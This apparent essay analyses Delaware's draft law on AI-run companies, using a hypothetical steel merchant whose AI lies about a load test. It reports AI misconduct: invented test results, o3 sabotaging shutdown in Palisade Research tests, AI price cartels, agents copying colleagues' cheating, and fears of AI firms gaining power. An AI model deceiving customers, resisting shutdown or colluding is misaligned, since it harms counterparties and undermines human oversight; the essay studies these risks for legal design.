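Tubing Co is the obvious defendant because it made the sale. The Delaware General Assembly's draft presumes that an AIC's AI intended what it did, so the scaffolder should win fairly easily. Collecting the money is harder. Suppose Tubing Co has assets of $400,000 and already owes other people $250,000. The $600,000 judgment raises its debts to $850,000. If all the creditors rank equally and the assets sell for their full value, the scaffolder receives about 47 cents on the dollar, or $282,000. If the older debt is a bank loan secured on the company's assets, the bank collects first and the scaffolder receives $150,000.

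The scaffolder might then turn to the owner. The draft makes an AIC's owner liable if it "used the AIC to engage in fraud or any willful violation of law". It defines "willful" loosely enough to cover people who should have known that the law prohibits their kind of conduct, which lawyers would usually call negligence. If Founder LLC told the AI to say whatever would close the sale, it would almost certainly have to pay. The case is harder if Founder LLC only set a sales target and never read the AI's emails. Perhaps it should have known what was going on, but it's odd to say that an owner who wasn't looking "used" the company to commit fraud.

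Founder LLC also remains liable for its own conduct. The draft protects an owner from liability that rests "solely" on being the owner, and leaves other law in place. If Founder LLC chose a model it knew tended to invent test results, the scaffolder could sue it for that choice.

In an ordinary company, a salesperson who lied about the load test would be personally liable, even if the lie benefited the employer. Replacing the salesperson with an AI removes a defendant and probably the best witness. That leaves the people who set up the AI and the individual whom an AIC's owner may name to act for it. They are liable for what they did themselves, which may be very little. The draft does expose anyone who signs a public filing to prosecution, because they affirm it under penalty of perjury, but the lie about the load test would be in an email to a customer.

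The model provider probably has more money than everyone else involved combined. If the model tends to invent certificates, only the provider can fix that for every customer at once. But the scaffolder has no contract with the provider, and US courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial. The provider would also point out that it didn't write Tubing Co's sales target. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would help the scaffolder most if the fault lay in the model rather than in its instructions, but it can be hard to tell which is at fault.

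Finally, an insurer may pay for the harm. Delaware's draft allows an AIC to buy liability insurance but doesn't require it. If an insurer expected one $600,000 fraud every fifty years, it would charge at least $12,000 a year, and it could charge less to a company that had somebody check its AI's claims. This would give an outsider a financial reason to inspect the AI. However, liability policies usually exclude deliberate fraud. The presumption that the AI intended its acts, which helps the scaffolder win, could also help the insurer refuse to pay. And if thousands of companies ran on the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same month, a risk insurers try to avoid.

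### Why the money matters more than usual

Corporations have been full of people who fear prison and public shame, even if the corporation itself has, in the words of an old complaint, "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Prison punishes people by taking away years they wanted to spend in some other way, but a suspended AI doesn't age, and a copy of it can carry on working in the meantime. Shame depends on minding what other people think, and nobody has established that an AI loses anything by apologising, even if it apologises very well.

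The remaining deterrent is money, and a poor company has little to lose. Suppose the false load test earns Tubing Co an extra $50,000, and there is a one in five chance that the customer finds out. A company that could pay the full $600,000 would lose $120,000 on average, which is more than the lie earns. But after its existing debts, Tubing Co has only $150,000 of its own, so its owner would lose $30,000 on average and gain $50,000. On these figures, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter an owner who thinks only about money.

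### Delaware's capital test

The draft's answer is to require an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". On any given date, this means that the company:

- can continue as a going concern;
- has enough capital for the businesses it is in;
- can pay its debts as they fall due;
- has total assets greater than its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum amount;
- has cash, or securities that are nearly as good as cash, at least equal to that minimum.

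Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum. The draft gives no figure, so suppose the minimum is $100,000 and Tubing Co holds $120,000 of its assets in cash. Before the dispute with the scaffolder, Tubing Co passes both numerical conditions. Its assets of $400,000 exceed its liabilities plus the minimum, which total $350,000, and it has enough cash.

Now suppose the company's AI signs a contract with another customer and promises to pay $80,000 if a delivery is late. The promise is a contingent liability, even though no money has changed hands and the delivery may well arrive on time. If the full $80,000 is counted, the company fails.

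| | At the start | After the $80,000 promise | After the scaffolder's judgment, without the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total assets** | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| **Liabilities** | $250,000 | $330,000 | $850,000 |
| **Liabilities plus the minimum** | $350,000 | $430,000 | $950,000 |
| **Result** | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The draft doesn't specify whether to count a contingent liability in full. US bankruptcy courts usually multiply such a debt by the chance that it will fall due. Under that method, if the delivery has a 25% chance of being late, the promise counts as $20,000 and Tubing Co still passes. It passes whenever the chance is below 62.5%. An AI that makes dozens of such promises a day would need a rule on which method to use.

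The vaguer conditions could matter even more. "Sufficient capital" might mean enough to pay the usual bills, or enough to pay for the damage if the tubing is bad. Under the second meaning, Tubing Co may never have met the condition.

An AIC may not pay its owner if it would fail the test afterward. Tubing Co starts with a margin of $50,000 over its liabilities and the minimum, but it can pay out only $20,000 in cash because it has to keep $100,000. Under the draft, if the AI pays out too much, the owner must return the excess only if they knew that the payment broke the rule.

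A person harmed by an AIC might also try to hold its owner liable by arguing that the company was merely the owner's "instrumentality" or legal agent. These arguments have some force when the owner chose the AI, set its goals and can switch it off. The draft blocks claims that rest solely on these arguments, provided the company was adequately capitalised at the time of the act.

Suppose the AI lies to the scaffolder on Monday, makes the $80,000 promise on Tuesday and lies to a second customer on Wednesday. If the promise counts in full, Founder LLC has the protection for Monday's lie but not for Wednesday's. The second customer would still have to prove that Tubing Co was a mere instrument or an agent, but Founder LLC would have lost a defence because of a contract it may not have known about.

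Monday's lie could have the same effect. The scaffolder arguably had a claim from the moment of the sale, even though it didn't know it yet. If that claim counts as a liability, Tubing Co started failing the test on Monday, and only the first fraud has the protection. That might be fair, but nobody reading the company's accounts on Tuesday could have worked it out.

### Does the owner have to refill the company?

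The draft's sections on the owner's money are hard to reconcile. Section 81-402 requires the owner to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce this on the company's behalf. After the scaffolder's judgment, Tubing Co needs assets of more than $950,000 and has $400,000. Founder LLC would have to add more than $550,000, which would be enough to pay every creditor in full. An owner who has to replenish the company's capital after each loss effectively has no limited liability.

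Under Section 81-303, however, ownership alone does not make the owner liable for the company's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise".

These sections can be read together by treating the top-up as a separate debt that the owner owes to the company, not to the scaffolder. Courts generally prefer a specific rule to a general one and try not to leave any part of a statute without effect. If section 81-303 always prevailed, the duty to add capital would have very little effect. Under section 81-403, that duty also continues if the owner itself dissolves, which suggests that the drafters took it seriously.

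Other parts of the draft point towards real limited liability. An AIC in the trial must tell its counterparties that it and its owner have "protections or liability shields", which would make little sense if the owner had to cover every loss. After an AIC dissolves, creditors with late claims can recover from the owner only up to the value the owner received in the winding up. The owner can also dissolve the company at any time, so Founder LLC might close Tubing Co on the day it heard about the load test, then argue that there was no longer a business to keep capitalised. The scaffolder would answer that the shortfall began with the sale.

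This is a draft, and no court has interpreted it. The wording seems to favour the scaffolder slightly, though the sponsors may well have intended the opposite. A cap would settle the matter, for example by requiring the owner to restore the minimum capital only once.

Even if the scaffolder is right, Founder LLC can pay only as much of the top-up as it can afford. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies to the trial, but nothing in the draft clearly requires it to stay that way. Founder LLC's owners also have limited liability, so they would generally not have to cover a shortfall.

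The draft also appears to contain a mistake. An AIC must reimburse its owner for amounts the owner incurs in lawsuits because of its ownership, unless the owner broke its fiduciary duties or the rules on payouts. Taken literally, this means Founder LLC could lose a lawsuit over the top-up, pay the $550,000, and then claim it back from Tubing Co. Tubing Co's new debt would then require another top-up. A court is unlikely to allow this, but the draft should include an exception for top-ups.

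### Penalising the AI itself

Arbel and colleagues think the law will need to do more than make owners pay. Thin identity, the link from an AI's act to a human, lets the scaffolder find out whom to sue. But the owner may be abroad, dead, bankrupt or impossible to find. Even an owner who can be sued and can pay may have been careful and had no idea what the AI would do. They compare the AI to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, because the employee knew about the plan and could have prevented the crime by not committing it. They argue that an AI agent is often in the same position as the employee. Its goals come from its training, its rewards and several layers of instructions, and no human knows exactly what goals the combination has produced.

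In response to the objection that this treats software as a person, Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI doesn't need to feel fear or pain. It only has to behave as though it pursues goals, and change course when one route becomes harder or more expensive. AI agents already do this when a tool breaks or a computer is slow, and even bacteria swim away from toxins. In their view, a fine is one more cost for the AI to take into account. Their online simulation lets readers change the legal penalties and watch how language models respond. It illustrates the argument, but a model that reacts to a simulated penalty may not react to one that a court might impose next year.

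A penalty also has to fall on the right AI, which is why they want thick identity, a way of telling agents apart by their goals. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins instead care only that at least one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and give Betty her money before a court can take it, so the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI could have either kind of goal.

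Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let themselves be shut down, which gives some evidence on whether shutdown would work as a penalty. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. At least some models therefore behave as though it matters whether they have other copies, so switching off one copy may not be much of a penalty.

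The A-corp, a company run by AIs, is meant to make it unnecessary to find out which AI caused a harm. However many AIs run the company, and however briefly each exists, the company pays the fine out of money they all need for their goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate how the AIs would protect that money by imagining two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy controls the company, it might let the other compare taxi fares to the airport, but it won't hand over the credit card until it trusts the other copy's intentions.

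This could deter an AI in cases where it would not deter the owner. Tubing Co's load-test fraud would earn $50,000, with a one in five chance of bankrupting the company. The owner would lose at most $150,000 in a bankruptcy, which makes the average loss at most $30,000, less than the fraud would earn. An AI that wanted to keep running the business would lose control of all $400,000 of the company's assets, an average loss of $80,000, which is more than the fraud would earn.

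But the AI doesn't own the $400,000. The owner can take the profits out, replace the AI, or close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that owners wouldn't naturally want to let an AI spend the company's money on goals of its own. They suggest that owners of successful companies might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets as they like. That would make fines more effective, but it would also give an AI with bad goals money to pursue them. Without a salary, a fine deters the AI only if it cares about the company's money for some other reason, such as an instruction to make a profit.

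Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability, partly to encourage people to use them. Courts could still make owners pay if they underfunded the company, mixed its money with their own, or used it to hide a fraud. The proposal allows for a later switch to unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed. Registration would have to be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle cannot check its credentials beforehand, and some customers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. A business that failed to check could share the liability.

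Another worry is that an AI might behave well only until it is rich enough to get away with misbehaving. Arbel and colleagues reply that a registered company keeps its wealth where courts can see and seize it. They also think that an AI with a good lawful income has less to gain by going rogue, and that other A-corps, which profit from a stable market, would help to stop one that did. Some fear that A-corps would slowly take over the economy, and they answer that governments can tax A-corps and that humans will still have the vote. These replies all assume that the courts, or the other companies, remain stronger than the AI that misbehaves.

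### If cheating spreads

The theory relies on AIs to police one another, but an AI that protects its own company's money may still join others in cheating outsiders. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, competing AIs formed price cartels. Agents inside one company might also learn bad habits from one another. For example, a sales agent that would rarely cheat on its own might copy a colleague whose cheating brings in orders.

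Even an AI manager that chose its helpers carefully would have this problem. It could test the sales agent, find it honest and give it access to customers, and the agent might still start inventing load tests after seeing a colleague close a sale with an invented one. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to keep auditing their helpers and reviewing their permissions. That would catch some of this, unless the auditors picked up the habit too. The manager might also have to keep its helpers from watching one another.

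A fine would help only if the agents learned from it. A sale can close in an afternoon, but a lawsuit may take years, so the agents could see many lies succeed before one was punished. An agent created for one afternoon's work would never see the fine, so it would have to rely on what its manager told it about the risk.

A-corps might still limit the damage. If agents mostly copied the agents they worked with, separating groups of agents could contain the cheating, for example by placing them in separate companies with separate credentials. Restricting access to bank accounts would not be enough, because an agent could learn to cheat from a supplier's AI during a negotiation. It also makes sense to fine the company rather than look for the agent that started the cheating, because most of the sales team may have done the same thing by the time a court hears the case.

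### Impunity, or somebody to sue

The historian Yuval Noah Harari and several Argentine experts have criticised AI-run companies as a route to impunity. Pessarini's article on the Argentine bill has the phrase "laboratory of artificial impunity" in its title. The critics are largely right that no one would go to prison for a decision an AI made without human involvement. They are much less convincing about a person who sets up an AI-run company to defraud people, because prosecutors can still charge that person. In Delaware, for example, sandbox participants would remain subject to the state's criminal and consumer protection laws, even if the committee granted them other exemptions.

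In the United States, criticism has mostly been about the owner's protection. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Delaware's protection for owners looked too generous and that the case for it was underdeveloped. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports his comments and a congressional inquiry. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the AIC, including any safety assessments and details of industry's involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

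The supporters reply that a legal identity gives injured people a party to claim against. That helps people who would otherwise face anonymous software, but it does little for the scaffolder, who already knows Tubing Co's name and address and is still owed more than $300,000.

A fairer comparison may be with an ordinary Delaware LLC, which anyone can already set up and let an AI run. An LLC has no general minimum capital, and its owner normally has no open-ended duty to add more. The scaffolder could be better off with an AIC if the owner's duty to top up its capital is as open-ended as it appears. In return, the AIC's owner gets express protection against instrumentality and agency claims, which is the hardest part of the liability shield to justify. Limited liability is useful to scattered shareholders who can't watch the managers, but an AIC has a single owner, who picked the manager and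 can turn it off.

Delaware also has a financial interest in the outcome. TechSpot, citing the news site Spotlight Delaware, reports that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the formation fees AICs could bring in. Corporate taxes and fees already provide more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Under the draft, the same official would chair the committee that admits companies, supervise the trial and set the minimum capital. A low minimum would attract more companies but leave less money for people like the scaffolder.

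### What the public could find out

Suppose ten customers had complained about Tubing Co before the scaffolder bought anything. State officials might know, because an AIC's owner must report adverse events and counterparties can file complaints, but the scaffolder would have trouble finding out. As Quinn reports, the draft exempts from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act many records that companies submit to the regulators. Committee members must keep the records confidential. Officials may share them with other agencies, federal and foreign regulators, grand juries and state auditors, but not with customers. If officials pass a complaint or the results of an investigation to the company, it may not make them public unless the law requires it.

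Some secrecy is reasonable, because an application describes a business's software and plans, and few companies would apply if their competitors could read them. But the state could publish the number of complaints about a company and whether officials upheld them, since this would reveal little about its trade secrets.

The committee may publish interim reports and must publish a final one within six months of the end of the last test period. The programme can start up to six months after the bill becomes law and then runs for 30 months, so the final report could be due 42 months after enactment. But the Act, including the duty to write the report, expires after 36 months. Even if the programme started at once, legislators might have to decide whether to extend it before they had seen the report.

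Courts would have little say in how officials ran the trial. The draft exempts the committee's rules and decisions from the procedures and judicial review in Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act. The Secretary of State could also issue emergency rules alone, for 60 days at a time. Rejected applicants would have no ordinary way to challenge the committee's decisions. Neither would a rival steel merchant who thought the committee had exempted Tubing Co from an important safety rule, or a neighbour of its warehouse. A court might still hear a constitutional claim. It could also hear the scaffolder's lawsuit after the harm had happened, since the draft gives participants no immunity from damages.

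Keeping judges out of a short experiment makes some sense, because lawsuits over admissions could outlast the experiment. The argument would be stronger if the public could see the records. Under the current draft, outsiders would have to trust the committee without being able to check its work or appeal its decisions.

### Whether other states would honour the shield

Suppose that, because of the load-test fraud, the scaffolding collapses in Ohio and injures a passer-by who never dealt with Tubing Co or agreed to go to court in Delaware. The draft applies Delaware law to an AIC's liability for such injuries unless the usual principles for choosing between states' laws require otherwise. An Ohio court would probably apply Ohio law to an accident there.

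Under the draft, Delaware law governs Founder LLC's liability. US courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed when they decide what its owners owe, but an Ohio judge would first have to decide whether this practice covers an AIC. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), which Arbel and colleagues cite for their own proposal, the Supreme Court held that a corporation from one state could make contracts in another unless the second state forbade it. After Wyoming created the first American LLC in 1977, lawyers worried for years about whether other states would respect its owners' limited liability. Most states now have rules for LLCs from elsewhere, but those rules don't mention companies with an AI in charge.

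The sandbox committee could make agreements with regulators in other states and countries to let AICs operate there. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to need mutual recognition between countries, and admit that it will be slow. An agreement between regulators might let Tubing Co sell steel in Ohio, but it wouldn't normally bind an Ohio court deciding whether the passer-by could collect from Founder LLC.

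## Who owns and controls the firm's AI

Founder LLC owns Tubing Co, but it may not own Tubing Co's AI. Tubing Co might rent the model from a large provider and have a small software contractor write the AI's instructions and store its memory of past deals. "Owning the AI" could then mean any of four things, each held by a different party.

| What someone can own or control | Who has it here | What they can do with it |
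|---|---|---|
| **The company that the AI runs** | Founder LLC | Take the profits, sell the company or close it |
| **The model** | The provider, which licenses it to Tubing Co | Update, retrain or withdraw it, within the terms of the licence |
| **The instructions and memory** | The contractor | Change what the AI aims for and what it remembers about each supplier |
| **What the AI produces** | Mostly Tubing Co | Enforce the contracts, sell the steel, use the price forecasts |

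Tubing Co owns the steel that its AI buys because the company is the party to the contract. Its rights in what the AI writes are weaker. US courts have held that copyright requires a human author, so a competitor might be free to copy a catalogue that the AI wrote by itself. The AI's licence may also limit what Tubing Co does with the output, for example by forbidding the company to train a competing model on it.

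If Tubing Co fell out with the contractor, it would keep its steel and its contracts, but its AI might lose its record of which mills deliver late. A purchasing manager who resigns takes similar knowledge away, but the contractor could also copy the AI's memory to a competitor within hours. Tubing Co should therefore insist on owning the memory and having it in a format that another model can read.

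A firm could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where no provider could alter it or switch it off. Most businesses instead rent access to a provider's model and have little say over the terms. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes how even the US military has had disputes with AI developers over intellectual property and how it may use their systems.

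### The owner's power to change the AI

Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, an AIC's owner may change the structure, abilities and training of its AI at any time. The owner has to amend the operating agreement only if the change would make the agreement's summary of those things incorrect. Nobody else has to approve the change, and the owner doesn't have to tell creditors. The agreement doesn't have to summarise the AI's goals, so Founder LLC could probably switch the AI from pursuing steady growth to maximising this quarter's cash without amending anything.

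The owner must keep a signed record of its own actions, which presumably include retraining the AI. But under the draft, only state officials, the present owner and, within limits, former owners have a right to see the company's records.

In an AIC, either the AI or the owner may decide to pay out profits. If the AI is saving $100,000 for a second warehouse, the owner, Founder LLC, can take the money as long as the company keeps enough capital. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, by contrast, shareholders who want a dividend have to persuade the board or replace it.

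The owner's debts can also change who controls the AI. Suppose Founder LLC owes its landlord money and the landlord wins a judgment. A court can redirect Tubing Co's payouts from Founder LLC to the landlord and, if these won't cover the debt within a reasonable time, order the sale of Founder LLC's interest in Tubing Co. The AI could get a new owner even though Tubing Co had paid all its own bills. The buyer might be a rival steel merchant, who could then retrain the AI and read every price the mills had quoted in confidence.

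An AIC can't own another AIC, but the draft doesn't limit how many a single owner may have, as long as each new business idea gets its own approval. A mill that asked three AICs for competing bids could be dealing with three copies of one AI, all with the same owner. The mill could discover the shared ownership by checking the public register, which names each AIC's owner.

### Whether the AI owes the company loyalty

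The draft gives the owner duties of loyalty and care to the AIC but states no fiduciary duty for the AI. General agency law requires an agent to act loyally for its principal. That duty might apply to the AI, because the draft calls it an agent of the AIC and lets general principles of law and equity fill the draft's gaps. The rule that only a person can be an agent wouldn't prevent this, since the draft counts an AI as a person when it is an AIC's manager.

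A court could also decide that the drafters left the duty out on purpose, since they wrote one for the owner. Delaware judges once disagreed about whether managers of ordinary LLCs owed fiduciary duties by default, and legislators settled the question in 2013 by expressly mentioning those duties in the LLC statute. The AIC draft has a similar clause on law and equity but doesn't mention fiduciary duties. The case for a duty is still somewhat stronger, because the legal term "agent" normally implies a duty of loyalty, but adding a sentence that states the duty would remove the doubt.

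An AI has no money to pay damages, so the main use of giving it a duty of loyalty would be to support claims against other people. Delaware law allows claims against anyone who knowingly helps a fiduciary to break its duties. Suppose a mill secretly pays the contractor to make Tubing Co's AI favour the mill's steel. If the AI owes Tubing Co loyalty, Tubing Co has a fairly direct claim against the mill for helping the AI to break that duty. Otherwise, it would have to rely on other claims, such as fraud. In either case, only Founder LLC could bring the lawsuit.

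### The company's representative or the owner's

Suppose Founder LLC asks Tubing Co.'s AI to sell it $250,000 worth of steel for $50,000. The AI refuses because the sale would hurt Tubing Co. Founder LLC then rewrites the AI's instructions and asks again, and the AI agrees. Shareholders can also remove a human director who refuses, but that director can tell a court why they were removed. If an owner overwrites an AI, a log may be all that remains of the earlier version.

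Whether this matters depends on who else has a stake in the company. Delaware courts generally let the directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary run it for its parent's benefit. If Tubing Co can easily pay its debts, the cheap sale only moves $200,000 between the owner's holdings. In such a company, an AI that obeys the owner also represents the company.

Now suppose that Tubing Co has assets of $400,000 and debts of $250,000. The sale reduces its assets to $200,000. Founder LLC gains $200,000 on the steel and loses its $150,000 stake in Tubing Co, so it comes out $50,000 ahead. The AI is now working for the owner at the expense of the company's creditors, who lose that $50,000.

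The AIC draft's capital rules give creditors some protection. They define a payout as any transfer of property to the owner, so the cheap sale might count as an unlawful payout. But creditors have no say in how the owner changes the AI. Creditors of an insolvent Delaware corporation can sue its directors on the corporation's behalf. In 2011 the state's Supreme Court denied creditors of an LLC the same right, and the draft is closer to the LLC rule. A bank that lends to Tubing Co could protect itself by making any unapproved change to the AI's instructions a breach of the loan agreement.

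Workers have less bargaining power than banks. Suppose the furniture maker's AI assures the welders that their shop will stay open as long as orders hold up, so some of them turn down other jobs. If the company's owners later change the AI, a signed contract would still bind the company, but an informal assurance might not. People often rely on a manager's word because they know the manager, but it would be unwise to rely on an AI's character in the same way, because someone else can change it overnight.

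An AIC has no minority investors, although its single owner may be a corporation with thousands of shareholders. In a larger company, a controlling shareholder with access to the AI's instructions could use it to take money from the other shareholders. If someone owns 60% of the furniture maker and all of a steel mill, and the mill overcharges the furniture maker by $200,000, that person gains $200,000 through the mill and loses $120,000 through the furniture maker. The other shareholders lose the remaining $80,000. Delaware law already requires controlling shareholders to treat the others fairly, but an AI could hide the transfer by overpaying the mill by half a percent on $40 million of orders, so that no single order looked odd.

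An AI is easier to examine than a human manager. The company could keep every version of the AI and its instructions, run the old and new versions on the same 500 past orders, and compare which suppliers they choose. It could also require approval for each change from directors with no ties to the controlling shareholder. An AI that only those directors can change would represent the company much better than one that anyone with the password can change.

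### What the model provider can do

A provider can unintentionally change how a company's AI negotiates by updating the model. Buyers in Liang and Xu's experiments got between 40% and 70% of the gain, depending on which company had made the model. On the furniture maker's order of 5,000 bundles, that range means paying between $88 and $79 a bundle, a difference of $45,000 in total. An update would usually change the result less than switching providers, but a company should still fix the model's version in its contract with the provider and test any new version on old negotiations before using it. An update could also make the summary of the AI in an AIC's operating agreement wrong, even if the owner had done nothing.

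A provider can also withdraw its service or refuse certain uses. Delaware's draft allows an AIC to conduct almost any lawful business, but a provider's usage policy may be narrower. If the provider stopped serving Tubing Co, Founder LLC would have 30 days to appoint another AI before a court could dissolve the company. A tested backup from another provider would prevent most of these problems.

The AI provider's computers may process the company's most sensitive figures, including its $100 limit. If the supplier rents the same model, they may also process the supplier's $70 limit. A human broker normally can't act for both buyer and seller without telling them. A provider with access to both sets of figures would know more than either customer, although two copies of a model with separate instructions are not quite the same as one broker. Both customers should ask the provider to promise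 in the contract not to read, combine or train on their figures.

The supplier can exploit a shared model even if the provider does nothing wrong. The supplier can rent the model, guess at the furniture maker's instructions, and run thousands of practice negotiations to find out which opening price and which excuses work best. The furniture maker could guard against this by varying its instructions or switching models between orders.

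### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a dispute between Anthropic and the US military, two courts have reached opposite conclusions about a provider's influence. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the department labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions.

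A federal district court temporarily blocked the department's measures in March, and the first final ruling came in August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's original case relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already in use, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that it had none. The government's version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring program can't interfere with the model. The restrictions on warfare and surveillance were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Judge Rita Lin found that the department had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government.

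In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), emphasising what Anthropic puts into Claude before delivery. Anthropic trains the model to follow a written constitution, and the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which, the California court noted, was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

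The statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority looked at what Anthropic does and did not require a bad motive. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress was concerned with covert sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading would make a supplier a security risk merely for being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department thought unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in the case, shares that worry.

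Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government also argued Anthropic might cut off its service at any time. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. That fear is reasonable for an army, but it applies to some extent to every model trained to refuse some requests. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

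Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

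The appeals ruling interprets a law on federal purchasing, so it doesn't determine who controls a private company's AI. It would most directly affect businesses that sell to the military. If an AI built on Claude managed such a business, the business might have to replace that AI to keep its military work.

A company like Tubing Co could shut its provider out of its computers and still have an AI whose refusals and bargaining habits the provider had chosen. That isn't always bad, since a model trained never to invent test results would not have told the scaffolding company that the tubing had passed a load test. In an AIC, where a single owner can change almost everything else about the AI, the provider's built-in limits may be the only ones the owner can't remove. Tubing Co's customers might be safer if the provider kept some control, even though Founder LLC would prefer to have all of it.

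### When AI-run companies grow rich

If Tubing Co makes money, its wealth legally belongs, ultimately, to the people behind Founder LLC. The human owners of an A-corp would be in the same position. In practice, an AI controls whatever profits the owners leave in the company, and a memberless company has no owners to withdraw them.

Suppose AI-run companies start with 1% of all business wealth. They reinvest all their profits and grow by 20% a year, while other companies grow by 5%. After about 34 years, AI-run companies hold half of the total. If a tax takes half of their profits, they grow by 10% a year and need about 99 years to reach half. If their owners instead withdraw and spend three-quarters of the profits, AI-run companies also grow by 5% and their share stays at 1%. The growth rates are invented, but the example shows that owners' choices about payouts can matter as much as taxes.

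Arbel and colleagues discuss the fear that A-corps would produce an "AI oligarchy" and gradually take influence away from humans. They first reply that AI will do more of the economy's work with or without A-corps, and that without them the profits may go to the few companies that develop the technology. A-corps could spread those profits among many owners. But the proposal requires only that owners be identifiable, so one person could own a thousand A-corps.

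They also argue that governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone as a basic income. Taxes on human work can discourage it because people may choose leisure instead, whereas an AI may have no use for leisure. A tax might therefore do less damage to an economy of AIs, though it could still drive A-corps abroad.

Their third reply is that voters could ban AIs from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. Voters could also require AIs to be trained in different ways, so that they didn't all develop the same goals. That last measure addresses a danger that ownership rules would not. A thousand A-corps with different owners could all run on one provider's model, and a change to that model could affect them all at once.

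These political remedies work only if governments keep responding to voters. In their work on gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because states need citizens' work and taxes. If AI-run companies paid most of the taxes, officials would have more reason to please those companies. The companies could also spend money on politics, as Dan-Cohen's Personless Corporation did.

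Arbel and colleagues want governments to start building the legal system for A-corps now, while AI agents are still limited. The same reasoning supports limiting A-corps' wealth by law from the start, before they are rich enough to oppose the limits. For example, an A-corp above a certain size might have to pay most of its profits to its owners each year. That would keep more of the money under human control, but it would leave the AIs with less to lose from a fine.

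## Whether the firm's AI could have free will

Suppose a builder abroad asks Tubing Co for 5,000 bundles of thin-walled steel tubing to use as scaffolding. The sale would be legal and would earn the company $80,000, but Tubing Co's AI works out that the scaffolding would probably collapse with workers on it and turns the order down. If a human sales manager had done this, colleagues would regard the decision as the manager's own, whether or not they agreed with it. Asking whether the AI has free will means asking whether its refusal could be its own in the same sense. The answer could affect the AI's role in the company, because an AI that can really choose might someday choose against the company's interests. It could also affect whether people blame the AI for its decisions, since most people think it unfair to blame anyone who had no choice.

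Free will is different from consciousness, which means having experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that neither requires the other. A being could in principle weigh its options and control its actions without feeling anything, and a passive being could have experiences without controlling anything. Free will is also more than autonomy in the engineering sense, which only means that a system, such as a thermostat, works without a person directing each step. Legal personhood is also different, because it is a status that the law grants. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* points out that newborn babies have this status long before they can make a contract.

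Philosophers disagree about whether free will could exist if determinism were true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together fixed everything that happens. Compatibilists think it could, and List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers took that view. Incompatibilists disagree, and some conclude that nobody has free will. Others, called libertarians, believe that people have free will and determinism is false.

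### Three conditions for a choice

On List's account, anything has free will if it meets three conditions: it acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it has more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs and desires control what it does. List would test whether an AI meets these conditions by asking whether they belong to the best explanation of its behaviour. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things fall. Similarly, if nobody can explain an AI's behaviour well without mentioning what it believed and desired, that is evidence that it really had beliefs and desires.

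List wouldn't credit a chess computer with free will. It seems to choose between moves, but a rule that links each position to a single next position describes it just as well. The same would be true of Tubing Co's AI if its refusal came from a line of code that rejected all orders for tubing with walls thinner than three millimetres. The refusal would be harder to explain by such a rule if a language model had read the builder's email, looked up the loads and weighed the profit against the danger.

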